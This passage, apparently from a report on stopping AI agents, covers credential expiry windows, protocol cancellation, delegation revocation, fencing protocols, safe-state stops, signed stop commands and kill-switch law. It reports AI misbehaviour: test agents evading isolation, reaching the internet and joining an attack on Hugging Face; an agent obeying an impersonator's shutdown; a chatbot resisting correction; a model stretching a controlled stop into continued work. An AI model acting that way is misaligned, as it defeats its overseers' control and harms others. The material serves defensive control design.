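The stock does lengthen the window. If a parent stops at second 100 after handing out heartbeats for intervals 11, 12 and 13, services accept the last of these through interval 16, which ends at second 170. The window grows from 40 to 70 seconds, or about 270 calls at the measured rate. Deochake says the operator can still stop the children by replacing the parent's heartbeat key. But each service then has to receive notice of the change over the network. He also suggests a grace period of three intervals, which likewise produces a 70-second window, though in that case he includes the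 extra time in the formula. A second delivery path achieved the same refusal rate in the simulation and leaves the window at 40 seconds.

Advance heartbeats are more useful for planned disconnections, such as maintenance on the signing service. But if the operator decides to stop the agents just after they receive an hour's supply, the heartbeats offer no better protection than a one-hour token. The operator can limit this risk by issuing advance heartbeats for a separate credential that allows only reading and other harmless actions.

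### Choosing the window

An operator can choose the expiry window based on how fast the agents work, what actions they can take and how much downtime is acceptable. Suppose the five sub-agents in the web-shop migration make 3.9 calls a second at their busiest.

1. List the actions that nobody can undo, and require a fresh check for each. In the migration, these include charging customers and deleting database tables. The window then matters only for the remaining actions.
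2. Decide how many of the remaining actions the team may take after a stop, and divide by its highest rate. If the operator can review and reverse 200 calls, the window can be at most 200/3.9, or about 51 seconds.
3. Find out how long interruptions in renewal usually last. A healthy agent survives any interruption shorter than the maximum age, so a 30-second maximum covers breaks of up to 25 seconds. With a 10-second interval and one second of clock error, the window is 41 seconds, which fits within the limit of 51.
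4. If the agents must survive longer breaks than that limit allows, slow them down, add an action budget or require fresh checks for more actions. Halving the call rate doubles the acceptable window to about 102 seconds. If this is still too short, the operator has to accept either more downtime or more actions after a stop.
5. Shorten the interval before lengthening the window. With a 5-second interval and a 35-second maximum age, the window stays at 40 seconds plus clock error, but a child loses access only after eight losses in a row. At 10 percent loss, the chance of that is one in 100 million instead of one in 10,000. For 1,000 children, the heartbeats then take about 34 kilobytes a second instead of 17.
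6. Stop the whole team on purpose and record the last call that each service accepts. Repeat the test with the renewal service switched off and then restored, and set an alarm for services whose clocks drift.

The operator should recalculate the window whenever it adds sub-agents or switches to a faster model. With 20 sub-agents instead of five, the migration would make about 16 calls a second, and the limit of 200 calls would allow a window of only about 13 seconds.

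## Work already delegated or in progress, and resuming after a pause

An expired credential does not stop work that another service has already accepted and can finish without it. At noon in the web-shop migration, the deployment service already has D's release, and E's database change is waiting in a scheduler.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, show how delegated work can continue after an apparently complete stop. An agent puts a message in a durable queue, which keeps its contents through restarts, and makes a reservation with a provider. The operator then cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. All three reports are true, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase. The reports cover only one task, one token and one process, and the queue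 had already accepted the message.

### Cancellation as a request

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that connects agents to tools on other servers. Its Tasks extension handles jobs that take too long for the caller to wait, and the Agentic AI Foundation gives database migration as an example. The server answers a tool call with a task number, and the agent's software polls until the job is done. The software can request cancellation with `tasks/cancel`. According to MCP's *Tasks*, the server must acknowledge this request but is "not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still be listed as working after the acknowledgement, and it may finish normally.

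The caller may delete all its records of a task as soon as it has sent the cancellation, including the number needed to check whether the job finished. This is fine for a user who has lost interest, but an operator who cancels for safety reasons should keep the number and continue polling until the task reaches a final status. Even a final status can be misleading, because a server may mark a task as failed once its allotted lifetime runs out, regardless of what happened to the underlying work.

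For ordinary tool calls, the Model Context Protocol has a separate, optional cancellation message. According to the protocol's documentation for the Ruby programming language, a request and its cancellation may travel over separate connections, so the cancellation can arrive first. A server may ignore a cancellation for a request it has not yet seen, and could then carry out the request when it arrives. The calling program reports the call as cancelled whether or not the server carries it out.

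In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol through which agents from different companies work together, a cancellation request is also only an attempt to stop the task. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for its version of the request, says a client should expect no more updates about a task after cancelling it, if the agent supports cancellation. The operator therefore cannot take silence as a sign that the work has stopped. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* describes a command that sends such a request and prints the task's resulting state, which is unchanged if the agent had already finished. The command has a time limit, but reaching it ends only the operator's call to the agent and does not show that the agent has stopped.

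These protocols guarantee little, for good reason. A server cannot take back a payment it has already sent, and it may need time to determine whether a job finished before the cancellation arrived. Zhu and Wang accept that remote work requires cooperative cancellation, but they do not treat an acknowledgement of the cancellation request as proof that the work has stopped.

### Work that someone else also authorised

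An operator could try to stop leftover work by revoking everything below the agent, including its sub-agents and theirs. But some of those agents may also work for other people. If the web-shop migration and a separate security audit use the same testing agent, revoking everything below the migration would also stop the audit's tests.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose revoking single delegations. They draw the agents as points in a graph, *G*, with an arrow for each delegation. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken chain of arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point, the root. Withdrawing a delegation *e* should then cut off

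*T*(*e*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*),

which means every agent that the root can reach with *e* in place but not without it.

Suppose the root delegates to A and B, both delegate to C, and C delegates to D. If only A or only B withdraws its delegation to C, C and D keep their authority through the other. If both withdraw, C and D lose their authority. Software that works out the two withdrawals separately and combines the results would therefore cut off nobody. Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals in random graphs. In about 21 percent of the sets, this shortcut left some agents running that should have stopped. The mistake matters most in an emergency, when an operator is likely to withdraw many delegations at once.

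Liu and colleagues tested their rule on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, running each 20 times. In 320 withdrawals, the agent concerned had another valid delegation. Their rule preserved the agent's authority every time, while revoking the whole branch always removed it. Both results follow from the definitions, so they mainly confirm that the code applies the rule correctly. A stop that covered only one organisation's own agents missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have reached another organisation.

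How often real agents share helpers is less clear. Thirteen of the 25 combinations included a shared agent, but Liu and colleagues chose the workflows themselves. They also examined 28 public LangGraph applications and found a component with several parents in 31 of 47 graphs. Those graphs show the order in which a program runs its parts, which only roughly indicates who delegated authority to whom.

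The rule works only where any one delegation is enough. If a payment needs permission from both the finance and security departments, withdrawing either permission should stop it. VERA also leaves the delivery of revocations to other software. It determines whether an agent keeps its authority, but not what happens to jobs already in the agent's queue. The testing agent may keep working for the audit, but that doesn't justify running a job that the migration queued before the stop.

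### Retiring one authority

Zhu and Wang's protocol deals with those jobs. Its goal is root-scoped quiescence, in which a retired authority can no longer cause any new effect at a listed service, while work under other authorities continues. The root in the web-shop example is the company's original permission for the migration. The protocol has five steps:

1. **Retire the authority.** A central ledger marks the permission as retired, after which nobody can use it to issue or extend other permissions. In the same indivisible step, the ledger fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages in transit.
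2. **Find the work that depends on it.** Every task, credential, queued message and reservation has a record of the permission it relies on.
3. **Fence each provider.** Each service installs a barrier and refuses any later action that relies on the retired permission. It issues a receipt for each action that it accepted before the barrier and that was still open at the stop or arrived after it.
4. **Account for messages in transit.** Each message between services has its own number and must end up accepted, refused or expired.
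5. **Combine the certificates.** Each service signs a statement of what it has closed, and a verifier checks that the statements fit together and cover the whole list.

The services cannot all install their fences at the moment the ledger retires the permission. Suppose the operator retires the migration's permission at noon and the code repository installs its fence at 12:00:04. A push from C succeeds and gets a receipt if it arrives at 12:00:02, but fails if it arrives at 12:00:06. The outcome depends on the order of events in the repository's own log, so the repository's clock need not agree with the ledger's. The database rejects E's change when it comes due at 12:30 if the database has a fence and the change is still tied to the retired permission.

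The verifier has to account for messages separately because accurate reports from two services can both miss a message in transit between them. The scheduler might report that it has sent nothing, then send a job a moment later. If the database reports that it has received nothing just before that job arrives, neither report includes the job, but it is still live. The verifier matches messages one by one rather than comparing the numbers sent and received, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

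When a permission is retired, a job using it on a shared agent can continue only if another current permission is sufficient for it. The job moves to that permission in one indivisible step, without changing the operation or widening its effects. Suppose an audit and a migration share an agent, and the migration's permission is retired. A test run can continue if the audit's permission alone covers it, but if the run needed both permissions, it ends even though the audit's is still current.

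The protocol can incorporate other stopping mechanisms. A lapsed credential, such as one tied to heartbeats, can count as evidence for one service if the clock is trustworthy and the evidence also covers any work started with that credential.

### Three verdicts

The verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means every listed service has a fence and has accounted for all the work under the retired permission. "Not quiescent" means the evidence shows something still open, such as a queued job, or an action that a service accepted after its fence. "Indeterminate" means the evidence shows neither, but some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory. If a job is live and evidence is also missing, the verdict is "not quiescent", so the verifier never reports a known danger as uncertainty.

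A timeout never changes either of the other verdicts to "quiescent", because a queue that has not responded for an hour may still hold a message that it will deliver tomorrow. Zhu and Wang also rule out declaring success because the retries have run out, because most services agree, or because the agent reports that it has stopped. As a result, a service that never recovers can prevent a "quiescent" verdict forever.

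Activity can continue after a verdict of "quiescent". D's rollout may still be spreading across the servers, because the deployment service accepted it before its fence went up. The verdict also doesn't reverse anything. Zhu and Wang treat repairs as separate work that needs its own authorisation, so the migration agent could not roll back the release under its retired permission.

If a provider can neither list nor block its pending work, the only safe verdict is "indeterminate". The provider might have nothing pending, or it might hold a delayed instruction to charge a customer tomorrow, and the verifier would observe the same evidence either way. A verifier that declares the provider quiescent will be wrong in the second case, and one that never does so will withhold a correct verdict in the first. Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier limited to this evidence can avoid both errors.

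Certifying that delegated work has ended is harder when agents work across companies. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes a protocol for "potentially opaque" agents that cooperate without seeing each other's internal state. This protects each company's secrets, but an operator would need more from the other company to certify that the work has ended, such as a fence, a complete list of pending work or an expiry date that the other company enforces.

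Zhu and Wang tested their ledger and fences in 17 cases on a local system. In the main comparison, a worker program schedules an action, receives and acknowledges a cancellation, and then attempts the action anyway. The action went through in both cases with cancellation alone. It also went through when the ledger had retired the permission but the service had no fence. With a fence, the service refused the action in both cases. It also refused after a restart and when a second program held an old copy of the ledger. In two other cases, where a provider was opaque or a fence was missing, the verdict was "indeterminate".

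All 17 outcomes matched those Zhu and Wang had specified, and a separate checking program also rejected 44 records they had falsified. The comparison shows that the fence, rather than the cancellation or the retirement, stopped the late action. But the actions were harmless log entries, and the tests used no real MCP server, A2A agent or cloud provider. The tests therefore support the protocol's logic but don't show whether providers would build the fences and inventories it needs.

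### Stopping in a safe state

Fences prevent new effects but can cut a job off halfway. Suppose E's database change copies 480,000 payment records to a new table at 1,000 a second, which takes eight minutes. If the shop already reads from the new table and E stops after four minutes, half of the records are missing from the table the shop uses. A much shorter interruption can leave a payment in doubt. If the operator kills the harness after it has sent a charge but before the reply arrives, the customer may or may not have paid. Sending the charge again could take the money twice, so someone has to check with the payment processor first.

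A system is in a safe state if it can wait there for as long as the pause lasts and people can either continue the work or undo it. Developers can design a job to reach such states often. For example, E could copy the records in batches of 20,000, each as a database transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. The shop would keep using the old table until the new one was complete, and the job would also have to copy any payments made in the meantime. Killing E would then waste at most 20 seconds of copying and leave the shop working.

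Pausing an agent can do more harm than killing it. An agent paused in the middle of a transaction may keep a lock on a database table, which prevents the shop from recording new payments. If the operator kills the agent instead, the database normally detects the broken connection, undoes the transaction and releases the lock. A paused agent's reservations may also expire before it resumes. The harness should finish or cancel open transactions before pausing the agent, and record when each reservation ends.

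Engineers have long made similar choices for industrial machines. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The last column gives the nearest equivalent for an agent.

| Category | What the machine does | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power to its moving parts at once | The operator kills the processes and blocks all actions immediately |
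| 1 | Comes to a controlled stop under power, then loses power | The harness finishes the current batch, then loses its access |
| 2 | Comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | The harness pauses at a check, with its credentials still valid |

The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. The same restriction makes sense for an agent that the operator no longer trusts, because a sub-agent or background program that missed the pause can still use any credentials that stay valid during it.

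The better category depends on what the agent is doing. E should finish its batch if it is copying records correctly, but if it is deleting the wrong records, an immediate stop saves the ones that remain. An operator may not know which is happening, so the choice is easier if developers have already marked the steps that are dangerous to interrupt.

A controlled stop can also bring back the need for the agent's cooperation. If the model decides what counts as finishing, it can continue the task and describe the work as cleanup. Developers can avoid this by writing the finishing routine beforehand and having the harness run it without consulting the model. A gate can admit only the steps in that routine, and a watcher can kill the harness if the routine takes too long. With 20-second batches, a limit of 30 seconds would normally be enough.

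When an agent pauses, the jobs it started on other servers may keep running. The MCP Tasks extension has requests for checking, updating and cancelling a task but none for pausing one. The agent's operator has to decide whether to let each remote job finish or try to cancel it.

### What to check before resuming

Under IEC 60204-1, resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it with a separate start command. Resuming an agent after a deliberate pause should also require a separate command. The simple polling loop, which continues as soon as the flag returns to "run", is adequate after a brief network fault but not after an operator stops the agent because of a mistake.

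Before resuming the agent, the operator first needs to check whether the mistake is still there. In the web-shop migration, the parent agent's saved conversation still contains its misreading of the configuration file, so if it resumes from that conversation, it may continue with the wrong plan. The operator can correct the saved conversation or start a new run with an accurate account of what has been done.

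That account has to include whatever happened during the pause. The harness should look up every remote task and every payment whose outcome it does not know. An MCP server may discard a task after its lifetime ends, so if the lifetime is one hour and the pause lasts two, the result may no longer exist. Running the job again could repeat its effects. Some agent frameworks also repeat completed steps automatically when they resume, so the harness needs its own record of finished actions.

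After a pause, the agent should resume with new credentials. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, a retired permission never becomes valid again and further work requires a new grant, so old messages stay harmless. If the operator instead revived the old permission at 2 p.m., a job left over from the morning could use it too.

Restoring an agent from a saved copy must not restore the budget it has already spent. Suppose an agent with a limit of 100 units has spent 70 when it is paused, and the operator restores a copy saved when it had spent 20. If the copy includes the running total, the agent can spend another 80, for a total of 150. In their work on self-modifying agents, Zhu and Wang avoid this by keeping the total in an outside ledger, which would allow only the remaining 30. Their system also treats a restored agent as a new one, even if its code is identical, and does not reinstate its old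 approvals and reservations.

Zhu and Wang also address the danger of two copies of an agent running at once. If an operator starts the restored agent in one step and shuts out the old one in another, a crash between the steps can leave both able to act. Their ledger makes both changes in a single step, and their prototype passed all 16 of its crash tests.

Approvals go out of date as well. If a release was approved at 11:55, when the shop was quiet, deploying it during the evening rush may be unwise. During the pause, a developer may have changed the same code, or another agent may have altered the database. The harness can detect some of these changes by recording version numbers when it pauses and comparing them when it resumes. It should request a new approval if anything the old one depended on has changed.

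The person who authorises resumption should have authority over the task and understand why it stopped. The agent should not be able to supply that authorisation itself, directly or through others. Zhu and Wang consider a similar case, in which several apparently separate certifiers approve a modified agent that controls them all. In their protocol, a certifier's independence depends on who controls it, not on its name. By that standard, the parent agent could not resume the migration on the approval of its five sub-agents. If only a network outage caused the pause, the harness can reasonably resume by itself once the checks succeed, since nobody objected to the work.

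Suppose the operator has corrected the parent agent's mistake and wants to resume the migration at 2 p.m. For the table, suppose also that the fences took effect within seconds of noon and that C's push reached the repository just before the fence there took effect.

| Sub-agent | What the operator finds at 2 p.m. | Before it resumes |
|---|---|---|
| A | It stopped while waiting for the model's reply | Discard the old reply and give A the corrected plan |
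| B | Its tests finished at 12:08 | Run them again if the code has changed |
| C | The repository accepted its push | Review the pushed code and reverse it if it is wrong |
| D | The deployment service completed the rollout | Decide whether to keep the release, and authorise a rollback if not |
| E | The database refused its change at 12:30 | Check the database's current state and approve a new change |

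## Who may send the stop, and what the law requires

One command stopped the web-shop migration at noon, and the operator resumes it with another at 2 p.m. An outsider who can forge these commands can halt healthy agents, denying the company their work, or restart agents that the operator had stopped, possibly while the operator believes they are still halted.

Perez describes a forged stop that caused more than a delay. A stranger changed his display name to match an agent owner's and gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges. Like the models that obeyed planted halt requests in tests, it did not check who was asking.

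### Signed commands and their scope

A digital signature lets the software that receives a command check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it. A signature does not prevent replay, in which someone saves a genuine command and sends it again. An attacker who replays Monday's "resume" on Tuesday could undo Tuesday's stop. Each command therefore needs a serial number or a timestamp, and the receiver should reject any command older than the last one it accepted. The signed text also has to name the agents it covers. Otherwise an attacker could send a command meant for one team's agents to every agent in the company.

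*The Covenant* (Howlett, 2026) proposes a standard for such commands, formally named the Artificial Intelligence Governance Control and Service Exchange Protocol (AIGCSEP). Like Aylward's proposal, it is an individual Internet-Draft without IETF endorsement, and it expires on December 10, 2026. It arranges governments, companies, users and agents in a tree, and an issuer may stop only what is below it in the tree. Each command includes a level, scope, reason, issuer, time, signature and optional expiry date. Because level and scope are separate, a company can suspend a single agent or halt all of them.

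| Level | Effect | Who can restart the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Suspend | Outgoing calls pause, incoming requests wait, and the agent keeps its state | The issuer or a higher authority |
| 1, Terminate | The session ends, and unsettled payments become void | The agent's operator |
| 2, Halt | Everything in scope ends at once without an orderly shutdown, and no new agents can start there | The issuer or a higher authority |

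A regulator that distrusts an agent's operator should avoid level 1, because the operator could start the agent again unless some other restriction applied.

These stops do not rely on the model to obey. Each agent has a signed badge, which participating services check against a public registry before they accept a connection. A separate program holds the agent's outside credentials and makes calls on its behalf. Once an authority revokes the badge, the services refuse the agent and its unsettled payments freeze. The agent can still run on its own machine and use services that do not take part. The draft reports no tests.

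Some of the draft's sample commands contain mistakes that an implementer could easily copy. One command, which suspends a user's agents, is signed with the session key, which Howlett assigns to the running AI process. If a receiver accepted such a signature, an agent could sign its own resume command. This is probably a slip, because the draft elsewhere keeps operators' keys away from agents. The same command expires after an hour and three-quarters, but the draft does not explain whether the agents then restart. If they do, they restart when the operator does nothing, whereas under a lease they would stop. In another sample, the Federal Trade Commission halts all of a company's agents, but the draft's sample list of bodies with authority to stop them contains only the company, New Jersey and the federal government. A receiver that applied the list strictly would reject the commission's order.

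Howlett requires approval by several people only for the root key at the top of each tree, and leaves open how legislators or judges should share such a key. Requiring more people makes a forged or mistaken command less likely but slows a genuine one. Suppose three people hold keys, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of responding within a minute. The chance that a stop goes out within that minute is 99 percent if any one of them can send it, 90 percent if two must agree, and 51 percent if all three must.

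Resuming can usually wait, so an operator can require one signature to stop the agents and two to resume them. A thief with one key could then halt the agents but not restart them. To limit the damage, the operator can restrict each key to one team's agents and require a second signature to stop all the agents in the company.

Giving many people the power to stop a machine does not ensure that anyone will use it. Perez recounts that in February 2026 an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man who had fallen. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Someone on duty should likewise be responsible for stopping AI agents, even if many others are allowed to.

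### Whose agent is it?

A valid key is useless if nobody knows whose agents are causing the trouble. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that were not supposed to communicate with one another found a way to do so and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Perez bases this account on two OpenAI publications, a Guardian article and an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, organisations that study the risks of advanced AI.

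Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but had no control over the machines they ran on. OpenAI controlled the agents but needed four more days to connect them with the attack. During that time, the agents could in principle have turned to another target, and Hugging Face would not have known whom to call.

Howlett's badge names an agent's owner, which would help a service that notices a legitimate agent malfunctioning. But an agent that breaks in is unlikely to present its badge. A service can refuse any caller without one, but it still won't know who runs that caller. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes registering each agent to an identified legal person, which would let investigators find who is responsible once they had identified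 the agent.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

To learn what happens in practice, Perez studied 1,400 incidents from the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify each incident independently under rules he had fixed beforehand. They first judged whether AI was central to the harm, and 1,213 incidents met that test. For these, they recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements by a set procedure and decided the cases involving agentic systems or physical harm himself.

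No stop occurred in 972 of the incidents, or 80 percent. Switching a system off after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. In the other 241, the stop most often came from a decision by a company or other private body (76), followed by orders from government agencies (58) and courts (41) and cut-offs by platforms or cloud providers (34). An automatic cut-off inside the system caused only 32 of the stops.

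The table breaks the incidents down by how independently the system acted. Its figures follow from Perez's totals and percentages.

| System | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Stop possible but absent | Absent because the technology was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 538 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 59 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 35 | 30 |

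Where a stop was absent, Perez usually found that the means to stop the system existed but nobody had the legal authority to use them or require their use. In 30 of the 35 agentic cases, however, someone would first have had to build the technology. These 30 cases are limited evidence about language-model agents because they comprise 15 vehicles, 8 robots, 6 software agents and one other system. Among the 82 agentic incidents in which no stop was used, it was more common for a stop to be available but unused than to be absent. Better technology alone would not have helped in the incidents where an available stop went unused.

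Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In one, a robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and in the other, a chatbot resisted its operators' first corrections. Perez used a version of the catalogue that predates the Hugging Face attack.

The coding by language models is a weak point. In about 80 percent of incidents, Claude and Codex agreed on what stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.46 for the first judgment and 0.32 for the second. Perez notes that kappa understates agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here.

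The two models can also agree on a wrong answer. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which they had agreed and changed the classification of five. He had picked hard cases, so that rate does not apply to the whole set. He has no agreement figure for the split between missing law and missing technology, which also depends on his decision to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps.

The catalogue collects reported failures and rarely includes stops that prevented harm, so the 80 percent is not the failure rate of stop mechanisms. The finding that built-in switches seldom ended a reported harm is more reliable than any estimate of how often they work.

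### Laws that require a stop

Governments can stop AI systems under laws written for other purposes. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Global access returned on July 1.

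Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain some binding requirement to stop a system or service: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots that address the same problem, and counting them as one raises the share only to seven of 28. Only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law apply to an AI system in operation. The other four apply to a service or its use. California's, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content.

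Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or critical infrastructure. The people who oversee such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The company that supplies the system must build this in. The organisation that uses the system must assign the overseers and, under a separate article, suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. The web-shop agent would probably not count as high-risk.

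The duty does not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. It postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Perez objects that the article leaves open who may order a halt, on what evidence, and what counts as a safe state. Public authorities can order a risky system off the market, but none may use the stop function. He also doubts that a human overseer would be reliable, because attention fades when a system rarely needs intervention. He cites a study of 41 oversight policies, which concluded that they rely on checks people cannot perform. An automatic trigger can stop a system without waiting for a person, which would avoid some of these failures.

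The act's recitals, its introductory text, come closer to an enforced stop by calling for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but impose no duties of their own.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create a power to stop AI systems in operation. It would cover a system only if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. The company would also have to offer the system to others and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions every year.

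A covered company would have to be able to do four things: stop inference (the running of a trained model), end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order any of the four, or another proportionate step, once a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include:

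- interference with a lawful shutdown instruction;
- unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage;
- a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe that much after 25 days.

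U.S. House records list the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on July 23, 2026. It went to the subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection with one cosponsor, and by early October it had not become law, according to Perez.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the supporters' case. Lieu and his cosponsor, Nathaniel Moran, argue that no rule makes developers keep a working means of intervention, and that the government had to misuse export law in June because it had no better tool. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network expects companies that can stop their agents to deploy them faster and in riskier work. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation describes a power to act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe. The bill's text is narrower. It would let the Secretary order a stop only after an incident,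 though the incident need not have hurt anyone.

Lieu's office cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the bill, but the bill might not have covered it. Its definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. The government could reply that the test ended once the agents left their controlled environment, but the bill's text is unclear on this. A model that a company uses only internally could also fall outside the definition, which requires the company to offer the system to others and earn money from it.

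TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an order to shut down a model could disrupt the companies that depend on it. TechTarget asks who controls AI inside business software and who is responsible when it causes harm, and reports that some business customers already ask for kill switches in their contracts. The bill partly addresses the risk of disruption by requiring the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of switching to a backup or an earlier version of the system. But a mistaken order could still halt thousands of unrelated businesses for days before anyone had to review it.

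Neither Article 14(4)(e) nor the bill mentions polling or expiring permissions, and neither limits how long a stop may take. The bill uses "as soon as practicable" only for preserving records, notifying users and confirming that the company has carried out the order. The department could add a time limit in its rules or in the voluntary standards it would have to publish.

The company has a duty to be able to stop inference whether or not the model complies, so it cannot rely on sending the model a message. But stopping inference would not stop work the agents had already handed over, such as D's rollout and E's scheduled database change in the web-shop migration.
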